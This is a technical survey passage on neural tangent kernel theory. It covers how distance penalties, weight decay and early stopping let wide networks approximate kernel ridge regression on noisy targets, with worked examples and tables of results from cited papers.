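With the penalty, each term of the sum is at most 1/(4β), since (s + β)² ≥ 4sβ, with equality at s = β. Noise therefore adds at most Nσ²/(4β) to the expected squared distance, however similar the training inputs are. Hu and colleagues bound the same distance, which they express as the norm of the ridge solution in the kernel's function space. Their bound on the noise part holds with high probability and not just on average, but its leading term in squared distance is Nσ²/β, four times as large as the bound above.

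Two training points are enough to see the effect. Suppose the network starts at zero output, both true values are 0.8, and errors of +0.2 and −0.2 turn the targets into 1.0 and 0.6. The inputs are similar, so the kernel matrix is

[[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]].

Its eigenvalues are 1.9 for the direction in which both outputs move together and 0.1 for the direction in which they move apart. In this example, the signal lies entirely in the first direction and the noise entirely in the second.

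| | β = 0 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of the signal fitted | 1 | 0.95 |
| Fraction of the noise fitted | 1 | 0.5 |
| Outputs at the two points | 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.86 and 0.66 |
| Squared distance due to the signal | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Squared distance due to the noise | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Total squared distance | 1.47 | 0.81 |

Without a penalty, more than half of the squared distance comes from fitting the noise, although the errors are only a quarter of the size of the true values. The two inputs have nearly the same output gradients, so moving their outputs 0.4 apart requires a large change in the weights. A penalty of 0.1 removes three quarters of the squared distance due to noise and about a tenth of that due to signal. It also introduces some bias, lowering the average of the two outputs from the correct 0.8 to 0.76.

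Noise can shift predictions more at new inputs than at the training points. Suppose a new input has a kernel value of 0.9 with the first training point and 0.7 with the second. Under interpolation, the noise contributes +2 and −2 to the two points' coefficients, which shifts the prediction at the new input by 0.4, twice the error in either target. The penalty halves both contributions and therefore the shift.

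A shorter distance also makes the linearization more accurate. The error of a first-order Taylor expansion is at most half the largest second derivative times the squared distance. In this example, the penalty cuts that bound by about 45% at the linearized model's end point. If the bound falls as 1/√n, a network without a penalty would have to be about 3.3 times as wide to get the same reduction. This is encouraging for the assumption of Hu and colleagues, but a calculation about the linearized model's end point cannot show that the network ends up there too.

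### The error bound for noisy targets

Having reduced training to kernel ridge regression, Hu and colleagues bounded the error of the ridge solution against the true targets, which the training procedure never sees. Let y* be the vector of true targets at the training inputs, all between −1 and 1. The noise has mean zero and Gaussian-like tails of scale σ, and its distribution may vary from one example to the next. The diagonal entries of the kernel matrix stay bounded on average. For a loss that lies between 0 and 1 and changes no faster than the prediction, the expected loss on a new example is, with high probability, at most

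½(√β + O(1)) · √(y*ᵀ Θ̂⁻¹ y* / N) + O(σ/√β) + Δ,

where Δ goes to zero as the number of training points N grows, provided that β does not shrink. The quantity y*ᵀΘ̂⁻¹y* is the squared distance that the weights would travel to interpolate the true targets from a zero start. It is small when the target function suits the kernel.

The proof first bounds the error at the training inputs. The ridge term shrinks the signal, which adds at most ½√β · √(y*ᵀΘ̂⁻¹y*) to the error, and the noise that remains in the fit adds about σ√(trace Θ̂)/(2√β). Both estimates again use the inequality (s + β)² ≥ 4sβ. A standard argument then extends the bound to new inputs by adding a term proportional to the norm of the solution. This norm measures the distance the weights travel, which also depends on the noise, so the noise enters the bound a second time.

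A larger β increases the first term of the bound and decreases the second. Hu and colleagues make the noise term vanish by letting √β grow slowly with N, for example as a small power of N. The resulting bound is larger than the one for clean targets by only a factor of order √β. They combined this with an earlier result for the kernel of two-layer ReLU networks, which shows that y*ᵀΘ̂⁻¹y* stays bounded for certain smooth functions on the unit sphere. The ridge solution can therefore learn those functions from noisy targets, with an error that goes to zero as N grows.

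However, the bound is of little use for choosing β. In the Gaussian process view, the recommended choice is β = σ², which does not grow with N. If the diagonal entries of the kernel average 1, the noise term is 2.5σ/√β with the constants from the proof. At β = σ² it equals 2.5, which is uninformative because the loss never exceeds 1. The theorem shows that learning is possible with a growing penalty. A fixed penalty may also do well, but the theorem cannot show this.

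Wrong class labels need one more step, because flipping a label does not add noise with mean zero. If the true label is +1 or −1 and the flip probability is q < ½, the observed label averages 1 − 2q times the true one. Hu and colleagues therefore treated these scaled-down labels as the true targets. Scaling keeps the sign, and so the class, of each label, and the remaining error has mean zero. The noise terms in the resulting bound on the classification error carry a factor 1/(1 − 2q), which grows without bound as q approaches ½. With more than two classes, the corresponding factor depends on how much more likely the correct label is than any particular wrong one.

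These bounds do not depend on the network's size because they apply to the ridge solution, which depends on the network only through its kernel.

### Tests with wrong labels in 2019

Hu and colleagues tested the methods on image classification with randomly corrupted labels. In their first test, which came closest to the theory, they trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 units to tell the handwritten digits 5 and 8 apart, using squared error and gradient descent on the full training set. Across the noise rates they tried, both methods did about as well as early stopping and had much lower test error than plain gradient descent, which fitted the wrong labels. The two methods performed almost identically, as the linearized model predicts.

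The second test used a convolutional network with 11 layers and 192 channels per layer to distinguish airplanes from automobiles in the CIFAR image collection. With 20% of the labels wrong and β = 16, both methods again beat plain stochastic gradient descent and matched early stopping. This time the two methods' results differed, which Hu and colleagues attributed to the randomness of the updates or the finite width.

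In both tests they froze some layers to make the networks behave more linearly. They trained only the hidden layer of the first network and all but the first and last layers of the second. The weights moved little, so they thought this had probably worked. The agreement between the methods therefore comes from networks they had set up to suit the theory.

Their best-known numbers come from a third experiment, with a standard 34-layer residual network (ResNet-34) on all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The table gives test accuracy in percent, measured at the epoch with the best validation result for early stopping and at the end of training for auxiliary variables.

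| Wrong labels | Early stopping, squared error | Auxiliary variables, squared error | Early stopping, cross-entropy | Auxiliary variables, cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.88 | 94.25 | 94.05 | 94.22 |
| 20% | 89.96 | 92.31 | 89.73 | 92.07 |
| 40% | 85.92 | 88.92 | 86.35 | 87.81 |
| 60% | 78.68 | 83.90 | 79.13 | 82.60 |

With 60% of the labels wrong, training with auxiliary variables and squared error was about five points more accurate than early stopping. A robust loss function from 2018, tested on the same architecture, had reached 82.70%. The method's results were good for 2019, and its accuracy at the end of training was within a point of its best epoch, so users did not have to find the right moment to stop.

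The third test is weak evidence about linearization. The table has no results for the distance penalty. The training recipe also included momentum, weight decay toward zero and a separate decay on the auxiliary variables, so the objective was not the one in the theorem. Half of the runs used cross-entropy, but the paper's theory covers only squared error. Hu and colleagues thought this network was probably not in the near-linear regime, and they left open why it performed well.

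## Weight decay toward zero: results of 2020 and 2021

The distance penalty is rare in practice. The usual choice is weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero. The two penalties are identical for a linear model that starts at zero, but very different for a wide network, because it starts with a great many random weights of ordinary size.

A network with 10 inputs, one hidden layer of 10,000 units and no biases has 110,000 weights. In the NTK parametrization, with starting weights of variance one, the length of θ₀ is about √110,000 ≈ 332. The distance the weights must move to fit the data does not grow with width. The distance penalty has zero gradient at θ₀ and keeps the weights within R₀/√β of it. Weight decay shrinks all 110,000 weights from the first step, and by the time ηt = 1/β it has moved them a distance of about 210 on its own. The Jacobian bound of Liu and colleagues covers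 only a ball of fixed radius around θ₀, and with weight decay the weights of a very wide network leave that ball early in training.

Most of the movement that takes the weights out of the ball is a uniform shrinking of their starting values. Whether this changes the kernel, and by how much, depends on how the network responds when all its weights shrink together.

### Output and kernel in homogeneous networks

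A network is homogeneous of degree k if multiplying all trained weights by a positive number a multiplies the output by aᵏ. ReLU satisfies φ(az) = aφ(z), so in a ReLU network without biases each trained layer contributes one factor of a, and k is the number of trained layers. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L₂ regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) works out how such networks train under weight decay in the infinite-width limit.

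Differentiating f(x, aθ) = aᵏf(x, θ) with respect to a at a = 1 gives

J(x, θ)θ = k f(x, θ).

Gradient flow on the loss with weight decay moves the weights by dθₜ/dt = −η[J(θₜ)ᵀgₜ + βθₜ], where gₜ is again the vector of training errors. Multiplying by J(x, θₜ) gives the equation for the output:

df(x, θₜ)/dt = −η[Θ̂ₜ(x, X)gₜ + kβ f(x, θₜ)].

The penalty thus enters only through the output itself. With the distance penalty, the corresponding term involved the weights directly.

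The gradient of the output is homogeneous of degree k − 1. Applying the same identity to it gives the equation for the kernel:

dΘ̂ₜ/dt = −2(k − 1)ηβ Θ̂ₜ + (terms that vanish with width).

The vanishing terms contain second derivatives of the network, multiplied by the training errors. In the limit, the kernel is therefore

Θₜ = exp(−2(k − 1)ηβt) Θ₀.

Its eigenvectors stay fixed, and all its eigenvalues shrink at the same rate.

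The theorem is conditional because Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari's argument that the extra terms vanish relies on a conjecture by Dyer and Gur-Ari about how products of network derivatives scale with width. Aitken and Gur-Ari proved the conjecture for polynomial activations, but for ReLU the evidence is numerical.

The exponential comes from weight decay shrinking the initial weights. Fitting the data moves the weights only a bounded distance, so in a very wide network θₜ is roughly e^(−ηβt)θ₀ plus a comparatively small learned part. Scaling the weights by e^(−ηβt) scales the gradient by e^(−(k−1)ηβt) and the kernel, a product of two gradients, by e^(−2(k−1)ηβt).

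### Why the output goes to zero when all layers train

For k ≥ 2, the kernel decays exponentially, and so does the term that fits the output to the data. The term kβf(x, θₜ) does not decay with the kernel, so it eventually dominates and drives the output to zero. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari proved this for squared error by solving the output equation along each eigenvector of the starting kernel. If an eigenvector's eigenvalue s is much larger than β, the network first fits the component of the targets along that eigenvector, in a time of order 1/(ηs), and then loses it in a time of order 1/(ηβ).

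The table shows their solution for a network with two trained layers and β = 0.5, whose output starts at zero. Each figure is the fraction of the target that the network reproduces along an eigenvector. With k = 1, the kernel stays constant and training ends at the ridge solution.

| Starting eigenvalue s | k = 1, end of training | k = 2, highest value reached | k = 2, at ηt = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
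| 10 | 95% | 86% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 67% | 29% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 17% | 4% | under 0.01% |

The three components peak at different times, roughly ηt = 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0, and none reaches its ridge value. Therefore, no stopping time gives the kernel ridge regression solution with β = 0.5. The match is better when β is small compared with the relevant eigenvalues. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found that with β = 0.002, a two-layer network followed the constant-kernel model's curve until that model was almost fully trained.

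At finite width, the output may not decay to zero. In the same experiment, they trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units on 200 images of handwritten digits. The loss followed the k = 2 prediction until after it reached its minimum, but the output did not decay to zero at late times, which they attribute to finite width.

A short calculation shows how the end point depends on width, without using the conjecture. If training converges to some θ, the gradient there is zero. Its inner product with θ gives

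β‖θ‖² = k f(X, θ)ᵀ(y − f(X, θ)) ≤ k‖y‖²/4.

The squared length of the final weights is therefore bounded by a number that does not depend on width, whereas ‖θ₀‖² grows with every added unit. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, each unit contributes at most 1/√n times the product of its incoming and outgoing weights' lengths, for an input of length 1. Summing over the units gives

|f(x, θ)| ≤ ‖θ‖²/(2√n) ≤ ‖y‖²/(4β√n).

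For fixed data and fixed β, the final output falls at least as fast as 1/√n. With 200 labels of size 1, β = 0.002 and n = 100,000, the bound is about 79, and the nonzero outputs in the experiment are well below it. To keep the final output useful, β has to shrink as the network widens. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari found the same scaling for linear networks with one hidden layer, where β must be of order 1/√n.

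In image classification experiments covering six orders of magnitude of ηβ, the number of steps to the best test accuracy was roughly proportional to 1/β. When training time was set proportional to 1/β, accuracy barely depended on β once β was small. This pattern did not hold for a fully connected network only 64 units wide or for a 50-layer residual network on ImageNet. The proposed explanation is that these networks were not wide enough for their tasks.

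### A ridge theorem for a network with one trained layer

A year later, Tianyang Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Regularization Matters*, proved what looks like the opposite result: a wide ReLU network under weight decay comes close to kernel ridge regression. Their network has one hidden layer,

f(x, θ) = (1/√n) Σᵣ vᵣ φ(wᵣᵀx),

with outgoing weights vᵣ that are +1 or −1 at random and never change. Only the hidden weights wᵣ train, and only they decay.

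So k = 1 here, and the two results agree. The factor 2(k − 1) in the kernel equation is zero. This is easy to check directly, since the gradient with respect to wᵣ is vᵣx/√n if wᵣᵀx ≥ 0 and zero otherwise. It depends on the direction of wᵣ and not on its length, so uniform shrinking leaves the kernel exactly as it was. With a constant kernel, the output equation comes to rest where Θ(f − y) + βf = 0 on the training set. At a new input x′, the prediction is then

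Θ(x′, X)(Θ + βI)⁻¹ y.

Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari give the same formula for k = 1. It does not contain the starting function f(·, θ₀), because weight decay makes that function's contribution decay as e^(−ηβt). Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues find that under the distance penalty, by contrast, the starting function remains in the solution permanently.

The theorems of Tianyang Hu and colleagues concern gradient descent at finite width and do not rely on the Dyer and Gur-Ari conjecture. The inputs are spread uniformly over the unit sphere in d dimensions, and f* belongs to the function space of the kernel. Let λ₀ be a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix, and τ the standard deviation of the starting weights. Their Theorem 5.1 requires:

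- a penalty β that grows with the sample size as N^((d−1)/(2d−1));
- a learning rate that shrinks faster than N^(−(3d−1)/(2d−1));
- a bounded τ, and a width n of at least τ⁻² times a polynomial in N and 1/λ₀;
- a number of steps t for which ηβt lies, up to constants, between the logarithm of a polynomial in N, τ and 1/λ₀ and the logarithm of a polynomial in τ, 1/N and √n.

With high probability, the outputs on the training set are then within a constant times √N(1 − ηβ)ᵗ of the ridge solution with the analytic kernel. The weights are within a bounded distance of the shrunken starting weights, (1 − ηβ)ᵗθ₀, whereas the usual result is that they stay near θ₀.

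Theorem 5.2 extends the result to new inputs. Under the same conditions, the mean squared distance between the trained network and f* is of order N^(−d/(2d−1)), and no method has a better worst-case rate over this class of functions. With d = 10 and N = 10,000, and ignoring constants, β is about 80 and the squared error is about 0.008. Ten times as much data would cut the squared error by a factor of about 3.4.

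A penalty that grows with N and the Gaussian process choice β = σ² rest on different assumptions about f*. Typical draws from a Gaussian process are rougher than the functions in its kernel's function space, and a rougher target needs less smoothing. Although the first penalty grows with N, it shrinks relative to the largest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, which grow in proportion to N.

The assumption on f* is more restrictive than it sounds. Because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z, the difference f(x, θ) − f(−x, θ) is linear in x for every network of this form, whatever its width. The network therefore cannot represent a target such as the cube of one coordinate. Biases would remove this restriction, but the theorem does not include them.

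Within these limits, the 2021 theorem covered a finite network throughout penalized training on noisy targets and showed that the network arrives near a ridge solution, which the 2019 work on the distance penalty had not done.

### Why the iteration window closes

The window has a lower end because the starting function takes time to fade. It has an upper end because ReLU units switch on and off during training. The kernel depends on which units are on for which inputs, and the proof requires these patterns to stay nearly the same as at the start.

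Let q = (1 − ηβ)ᵗ be the fraction of the starting weights that remains after t steps. Tianyang Hu and colleagues show that the learned change in any one unit's weights has length at most R, where R is a constant times N/(β√n). A unit can switch for an input x only if the learned change outweighs what remains of the starting weights, that is, if

|wᵣ(0)ᵀx| ≤ R/q.

The left side is the absolute value of a Gaussian variable with standard deviation τ, so the probability of this is at most about 0.8R/(τq). At first q = 1, and a wide network has a small R, so hardly any units can switch. But q falls exponentially while the bound on the learned change stays the same. With τ = 1 and R = 0.01, at most 0.8% of the units can switch at the start, 8% when q = 0.1, and 80% when q = 0.01. Soon after that, the bound exceeds 100% and no longer limits the switching.

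The same trade-off appears in their bound on the gap to the ridge solution on the training set. Up to constants, it is

√N q + N^(7/2)/(β²τ√n q).

The first term is what remains of the initialization, and the second is the error caused by switching. Longer training reduces the first and increases the second. For fixed N and β, their sum is smallest when q is proportional to n^(−1/4). The bound then also falls as n^(−1/4), so quadrupling the width n shrinks it by a factor of only about 1.4. The training time that achieves this minimum is about (log n)/(4ηβ) plus a term that depends on N, so it grows only logarithmically with width.

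The equations of Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari lead to a similar time limit. With k = 1, second derivatives of the output are homogeneous of degree −1 in the weights, so they grow as e^(ηβt) as the weights shrink. If they start at order 1/√n, they reach order 1 when ηβt is about ½ log n. The constant-kernel result at k = 1 therefore applies to infinite width at a fixed time and does not determine where a finite network ends up if training continues indefinitely.

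### Training without a time limit

Tianyang Hu and colleagues believed the upper limit on the number of steps was an artifact of the proof. They conjectured that the network's output converges to the kernel ridge solution as training continues indefinitely. They took their simulations as support, though these measured prediction error, not distance from the ridge solution.

A small example suggests that the conjecture is false as stated. The example has two orthogonal training inputs, both with target 1, and the network is trained by gradient flow. In the ridge solution, the outputs rise because units with outgoing weight +1 become more active and units with outgoing weight −1 become less active. The second effect lasts only while the starting weights keep those units on. Once the starting weights have decayed, the activity of a unit with outgoing weight −1 falls to zero, and the unit contributes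 nothing more.

At the start of training, about half of the units are on for each input. In the long run, only those with outgoing weight +1 stay on, about a quarter of all units. The output at the training inputs therefore ends at ¼/(¼ + β) instead of the ridge value ½/(½ + β). For β = 0.5, this is one third instead of one half. A larger ridge term could account for this difference, but not for the difference at other inputs. Halfway between the two training inputs on the sphere, kernel ridge regression predicts 1.06 times its output at the training inputs, for every β. For the fully trained network the ratio is 1.41, and making the network wider does not remove this difference.

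The order of the limits explains the discrepancy. If the width goes to infinity first, the units never switch and the ridge solution is correct, but they always switch if the training time goes to infinity first. The example has only two data points, while the theorems let N and β grow together, so it doesn't show whether the error rate of Theorem 5.2 holds under unlimited training. The network might estimate f* equally well without being close to the ridge solution.

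Later theory on long training with weight decay is consistent with these results. *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) studies smooth homogeneous networks with zero starting output, starting weights scaled up by a large factor α, and a penalty that shrinks as a power of 1/α. Until shortly before time (log α)/β, with the paper's time scale η = 1, gradient flow behaves like a kernel method, and the weights shrink but keep nearly the same direction. Shortly after (log α)/β, the network moves to solutions that satisfy the first-order conditions for fitting the data with the smallest possible weights.

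This is the same mechanism, since the kernel phase ends when the starting weights have decayed too far to determine the network's behavior. The setting differs in that the targets are noise-free, the smoothness assumption excludes ReLU, and the vanishing penalty makes the kernel phase end near interpolation. The theorem therefore does not directly refute the conjecture.

Lyu and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units and weight decay to add numbers modulo 97. It classified all training examples correctly within a million steps, but its accuracy on new examples stayed near chance. After about ten times as many steps, accuracy on new examples jumped to 100%. The delay grew when they increased the initial weights or reduced the weight decay.

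Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, derived a similar two-phase path for general losses as the penalty goes to zero. The weights first follow unpenalized training to a set of critical points, then begin to drift along that set toward smaller weights at times of order 1/β. *Favorability of Loss Landscape with Weight Decay Requires Both Large Overparametrization and Initialization* (2025) likewise reports that networks with large starting weights and a small penalty follow the kernel regime only at the beginning.

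Adding random noise to the updates can preserve kernel-like training. In *A Generalized Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis for Two-layer Neural Networks*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2020) add Gaussian noise to every gradient step. This noise is separate from any noise in the targets. Weight decay shrinks the weights and the noise spreads them out, with the noise level chosen so that the two effects balance at the initial distribution. Individual weights become independent of their initial values, but their overall distribution stays nearly the same, and the kernel depends only on that distribution.

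The theorem covers infinitely wide two-layer networks with smooth activations, at all times. Increasing the output scale keeps the distribution close to its start, but it also drives the bound on the remaining training error to zero. In that limit, the network fits noisy targets almost exactly, so the theorem does not lead to a ridge solution with fixed β.

### When leaving the kernel regime helps

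A network can predict better when it departs from its kernel, even though the kernel approximation then fails. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2020), whose paper also has the main title *Regularization Matters*, constructed a classification task that a regularized network can learn from far fewer examples than its tangent kernel needs.

Each input has d coordinates, and only the first two are informative about the label. In the positive class, the first coordinate is +1 or −1 and the second is 0. In the negative class, the first is 0 and the second is +1 or −1. The remaining d − 2 coordinates are random signs. Four ReLU units are enough to solve the task, one for each sign of each informative coordinate.

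Wei and colleagues proved that with fewer than order d² examples, every predictor built from the kernel values at the training points, including ridge regression with any β, has an error rate that stays above a constant. The network that minimizes the logistic loss with a very small weight penalty has an error rate of at most order √(d/N), so order d examples are enough. For d = 100, the network needs hundreds of examples and the kernel predictors need at least tens of thousands, up to constants. The random initialization fixes the kernel's features and spreads them over all coordinates, whereas the weight penalty favors units that point along the two informative coordinates. The same gap holds for squared error capped at 1.

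The advantage holds for the global minimum of the penalized loss, which ordinary gradient descent may not find. For infinitely wide two-layer networks, Wei and colleagues proved that a noisy form of gradient descent reaches a global minimum in a polynomial number of steps, but they have no such guarantee at finite width. Their result shows that a penalty that keeps the network close to its kernel also keeps the kernel's limitations, so the network needs a factor of d more data on this task. It does not show that weight decay handles noisy targets better than kernel ridge regression does, because the labels in the task are free of errors and the noise is in the irrelevant inputs.

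## Stopping early instead of adding a penalty: work since 2019

Stopping training early can also keep a network from fitting noise. The loss then has no penalty term, so the 2019 tracking theorem still applies. Its bound holds at all training times simultaneously, so a network stopped at time t is within order 1/√n of its linearized model stopped at the same time, even if the choice of t depends on the data. For smooth activations, early stopping therefore needed no new linearization proof. The open problems were when to stop and how close the stopped network comes to f*.

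### The stopped solution and the ridge solution

Setting β = 0 in the earlier formula for the distance penalty at time t gives the stopped linearized model's prediction. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, stopping at time t corrects a fraction 1 − exp(−ηst) of the starting error, and the ridge corrects s/(s + β). For small s, these fractions are close to ηst and s/β, which are equal if β = 1/(ηt), so training time acts like the inverse of penalty strength.

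The earlier example with two similar inputs had an eigenvalue of 1.9 in the direction of the signal and 0.1 in the direction of the noise. The true values were both 0.8, and the noisy targets were 1.0 and 0.6.

| | Stopped at ηt = 10 | Ridge with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction fitted at s = 1.9 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fraction fitted at s = 0.1 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Outputs at the two points | 0.93 and 0.67 | 0.86 and 0.66 |
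| Squared distance of the weights from θ₀ | 0.99 | 0.81 |

The stopped and ridge solutions are similar, but no single β makes them equal. Stopping acts like a ridge penalty with a separate β for each eigenvector, smaller where the eigenvalue s is larger. Matching the stopped solution along one eigenvector requires β = s/(exp(ηst) − 1). At ηt = 10, this is 0.058 for s = 0.1 and about 10⁻⁸ for s = 1.9. With β = 1/(ηt), the stopped model fits a larger fraction along every eigenvector than the ridge does, but the two fractions never differ by more than about 0.2.

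The difference matters most for very smooth targets, which lie mainly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue s, ridge regression leaves a fraction of about β/s of the target unfitted when s is large, while early stopping leaves only exp(−ηst). Beyond a certain smoothness of f*, ridge regression's error rate therefore stops improving, which is called saturation. Early stopping does not saturate, and Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) count this as an advantage over an explicit penalty in *On the Eigenvalue Decay Rates*.

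### Stopping too soon or too late

Tianyang Hu and colleagues, who proved the ridge theorem for weight decay, also studied the same one-hidden-layer ReLU network without a penalty. Let λ₀ be a high-probability lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the analytic kernel matrix. Their Theorem 4.1 assumes a width polynomial in N and 1/λ₀, a small learning rate and small starting weights. The squared error, averaged over the noise, then stays above a positive constant if the number of steps t is

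- at most a constant times 1/(Nη), or
- at least a constant times (log N)/(ηλ₀).

The largest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix is of order N, so before about 1/(Nη) steps the network has learned almost nothing, even in its fastest direction. After (log N)/(ηλ₀) steps it has fitted nearly everything in its slowest direction too, including the noise. A good stopping time must therefore satisfy, up to constants,

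1/(Nη) ≲ t ≲ (log N)/(ηλ₀).

The paper gives the ends of this interval in the opposite order, which must be a slip. As printed, the interval would be empty unless λ₀ were at least of order N log N, but λ₀ is at most ½ because the diagonal entries of this kernel are all ½.

The corrected interval is a necessary but loose condition. With N = 1,000 and λ₀ = 0.01, its upper end is about 690,000 times its lower end, ignoring constants. Theorem 4.2 is more specific, but it covers gradient descent on the kernel model, not the network. It shows that some stopping time gives the same optimal error rate as the paper's weight decay theorem, N^(−d/(2d−1)), and that the error of the interpolating solution stays above a constant.

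The stopping time in Theorem 4.2 comes from an explicit rule. Write T = Nηt, which is the training time when the loss averages the squared errors instead of summing them, and let sᵢ be the eigenvalues of the kernel matrix. Rearranged, the rule is to stop at the last step before

(σ²/N) Σᵢ min(Tsᵢ/N, 1) exceeds 1/(4e²T).

The sum roughly counts the directions that the model has fitted by time T, so the left side estimates how much noise the model has fitted. The right side tracks how much of the signal it has not yet fitted. When there is more noise, training stops sooner. Tianyang Hu and colleagues left a stopping rule for the network itself to future work.

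In simulations with 100 training points, kernel regression did about equally well with early stopping and with a ridge penalty. On images of the digits 5 and 8 with Gaussian noise added to the labels, early stopping did clearly worse than the ridge penalty, and at noise levels up to σ = 0.5 it did worse than no regularization. This is probably because the test counted only the sign of the output, which small label errors rarely change, while the stopping rule still ended training early to avoid fitting those errors.

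### How far the weights move to fit wrong labels

The distance from θ₀ also separates signal from noise when some class labels are wrong. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, analyzed inputs that fall into K tight clusters on the unit sphere. All points in a cluster share a true label, but up to a fraction ρ of the labels in each cluster have been changed. The labels of different classes are at least δ apart. The network has one hidden layer with a smooth activation and fixed output weights.

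The main theorem allows ρ up to δ/8, which is a quarter of the labels when the classes are −1 and +1. If the cluster centers are well separated, then after at most order K steps the network's output is closest to the true label for every input near a cluster center, including the training points with wrong labels. By then the network has learned roughly the average label of each cluster. If a quarter of the +1 labels in a cluster become −1, the average is 0.5, which is still closer to +1. The required width depends on the number and arrangement of the clusters but not on N.

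To fit the wrong labels as well, the weights must move much farther from their starting point θ₀. Suppose two inputs are at most ε₀ apart and their labels differ by at least δ. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak proved that, within a very large ball around θ₀, any weights that fit both labels are at least about δ/ε₀ from θ₀, up to constants, so halving ε₀ doubles this lower bound. As in the example with two similar inputs, the output gradients are nearly equal, and here they differ by only order ε₀.

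They concluded that penalizing the distance from the starting weights, as Hu, Li and Yu proposed that year, was a natural alternative to stopping. In line with this, *Early-stopped neural networks are consistent* (2021) places the stopped weights well inside the region around θ₀ in which a network can reach zero training error.

The spectrum of real data also favors early stopping. Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak found that, for a 20-layer residual network on 10,000 images of airplanes and automobiles, only 10 to 20 singular values of the Jacobian exceeded a tenth of the largest. Random label errors spread over all 10,000 directions, so most of their energy lies in directions with small singular values, which the network learns slowly.

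### Error rates for stopped networks

In the kernel model, the best stopping time balances the error from unfitted signal against the error from fitted noise. By time T, the model has mostly fitted the directions whose kernel-matrix eigenvalue, divided by N, exceeds 1/T. If f* lies in the kernel's function space, the unfitted signal adds at most order 1/T to the squared error. Each fitted direction adds about σ²/N of noise. If the j-th eigenvalue falls as j^(−1/b), with b between 0 and 1, then about Tᵇ directions exceed the threshold, and the noise adds about σ²Tᵇ/N. The two errors balance when T is of order N^(1/(1+b)), and the squared error is then of order 1/T.

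For ReLU networks with inputs spread over the unit sphere in d dimensions, b = (d−1)/d. Ignoring constants, T is about 127 when d = 10 and N = 10,000. The matching ridge term, β = N/T, is about 79, which agrees with the penalty in the weight decay theorem.

To carry this rate over to a network, a proof must bound three errors. *Nonparametric Regression with Shallow Overparameterized Neural Networks Trained by GD* (2021) identifies them as the gap between the network and its linearized model, the gap between the empirical and the analytic kernel, and the error of the stopped kernel model itself. The first two must be small on average over all inputs, but the tracking theorems of 2019 bound the gap at one input at a time, so the required width could in principle vary without limit from input to input.

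Lai, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ*, filled this gap for ReLU networks with one hidden layer by proving that the network converges to the stopped kernel solution uniformly over all times and all inputs in a bounded set. Li, Yu and colleagues extended this to deeper networks and derived the optimal error rate for general input distributions. They also observed that the error rate Tianyang Hu and colleagues derived under weight decay relies on uniform convergence without adequate support. That objection applies to predictions at new inputs, not to the network's closeness to the ridge solution on the training set.

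Their bound on the gap falls only as n^(−1/12), up to a logarithmic factor, where n is the width, so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many units. *How many Neurons do we need?* (Nguyen and Mücke, 2023) requires a far smaller width for networks with smooth activations and one hidden layer. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves the optimal rate for deep ReLU networks, including those trained with stochastic gradient descent, without assuming a positive smallest eigenvalue. *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* (2023) covers networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

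The table covers the case where f* lies in the kernel's function space. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and powers of the depth and input dimension. In every row, the squared error is of order 1/T.

| Work | Network | Width | Stopping time T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | One hidden layer, ReLU, one-dimensional input | Large enough | N^(2/3) |
| Yicheng Li and colleagues | Two or more hidden layers, ReLU | Polynomial in N and 1/λ₀ | N^((d+1)/(2d+1)) |
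| *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* | Deep residual, ReLU, inputs on the sphere | Large enough | N^(d/(2d−1)) |
| Nguyen and Mücke, 2023 | One hidden layer, smooth | T | N^(1/(1+b)) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Deep, ReLU | T¹⁵ | N^(1/(1+b)) |

With N = 10,000 and b = 1, the stopping time is 100, and the widths in the last two rows are about 100 and 10³⁰ units. In the same case, the corollary of Zhou and colleagues also requires nearly seven billion training points. The corollary establishes a rate but gives no guidance for a real dataset.

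The 2023 result of Nguyen and Mücke requires so few units that, for a fixed input dimension and large N, the network has fewer weights than training points. Such a network cannot fit arbitrary targets, and its empirical kernel matrix has a zero eigenvalue, so the 2019 proof does not apply. Nguyen and Mücke track the network only up to time T and show that its weights move by at most a constant times log T. Zhou and colleagues similarly rely on limited training time. Their bound on the squared gap between the network and its linearized model grows as T^(7/3), which would make it useless for unlimited training, but a large enough width keeps the bound small at a fixed stopping time.

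*Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) gives a sufficient width that depends only on N and d, so users can compute it without knowing λ₀. *Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression in Interpolation Space* (November 2026) proves a rate for shallow networks with an added attention mechanism, using a stopping rule of the same form as the one in Theorem 4.2. It also proves that ordinary kernel gradient descent with the same kernel and early stopping reaches the same rate, so the network has no proven advantage over its kernel in these theorems.

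### Choosing the stopping time from the data

The formulas for T depend on b and on the smoothness of f*, which are usually unknown. Yicheng Li and colleagues proved that choosing T with a validation set keeps the error rate optimal if the set's size is at least a fixed fraction of N, the targets are bounded and the predictions are clipped. It is enough to compare the network at times 1, Q, Q² and so on, for any fixed Q > 1, and keep the one with the lowest validation error.

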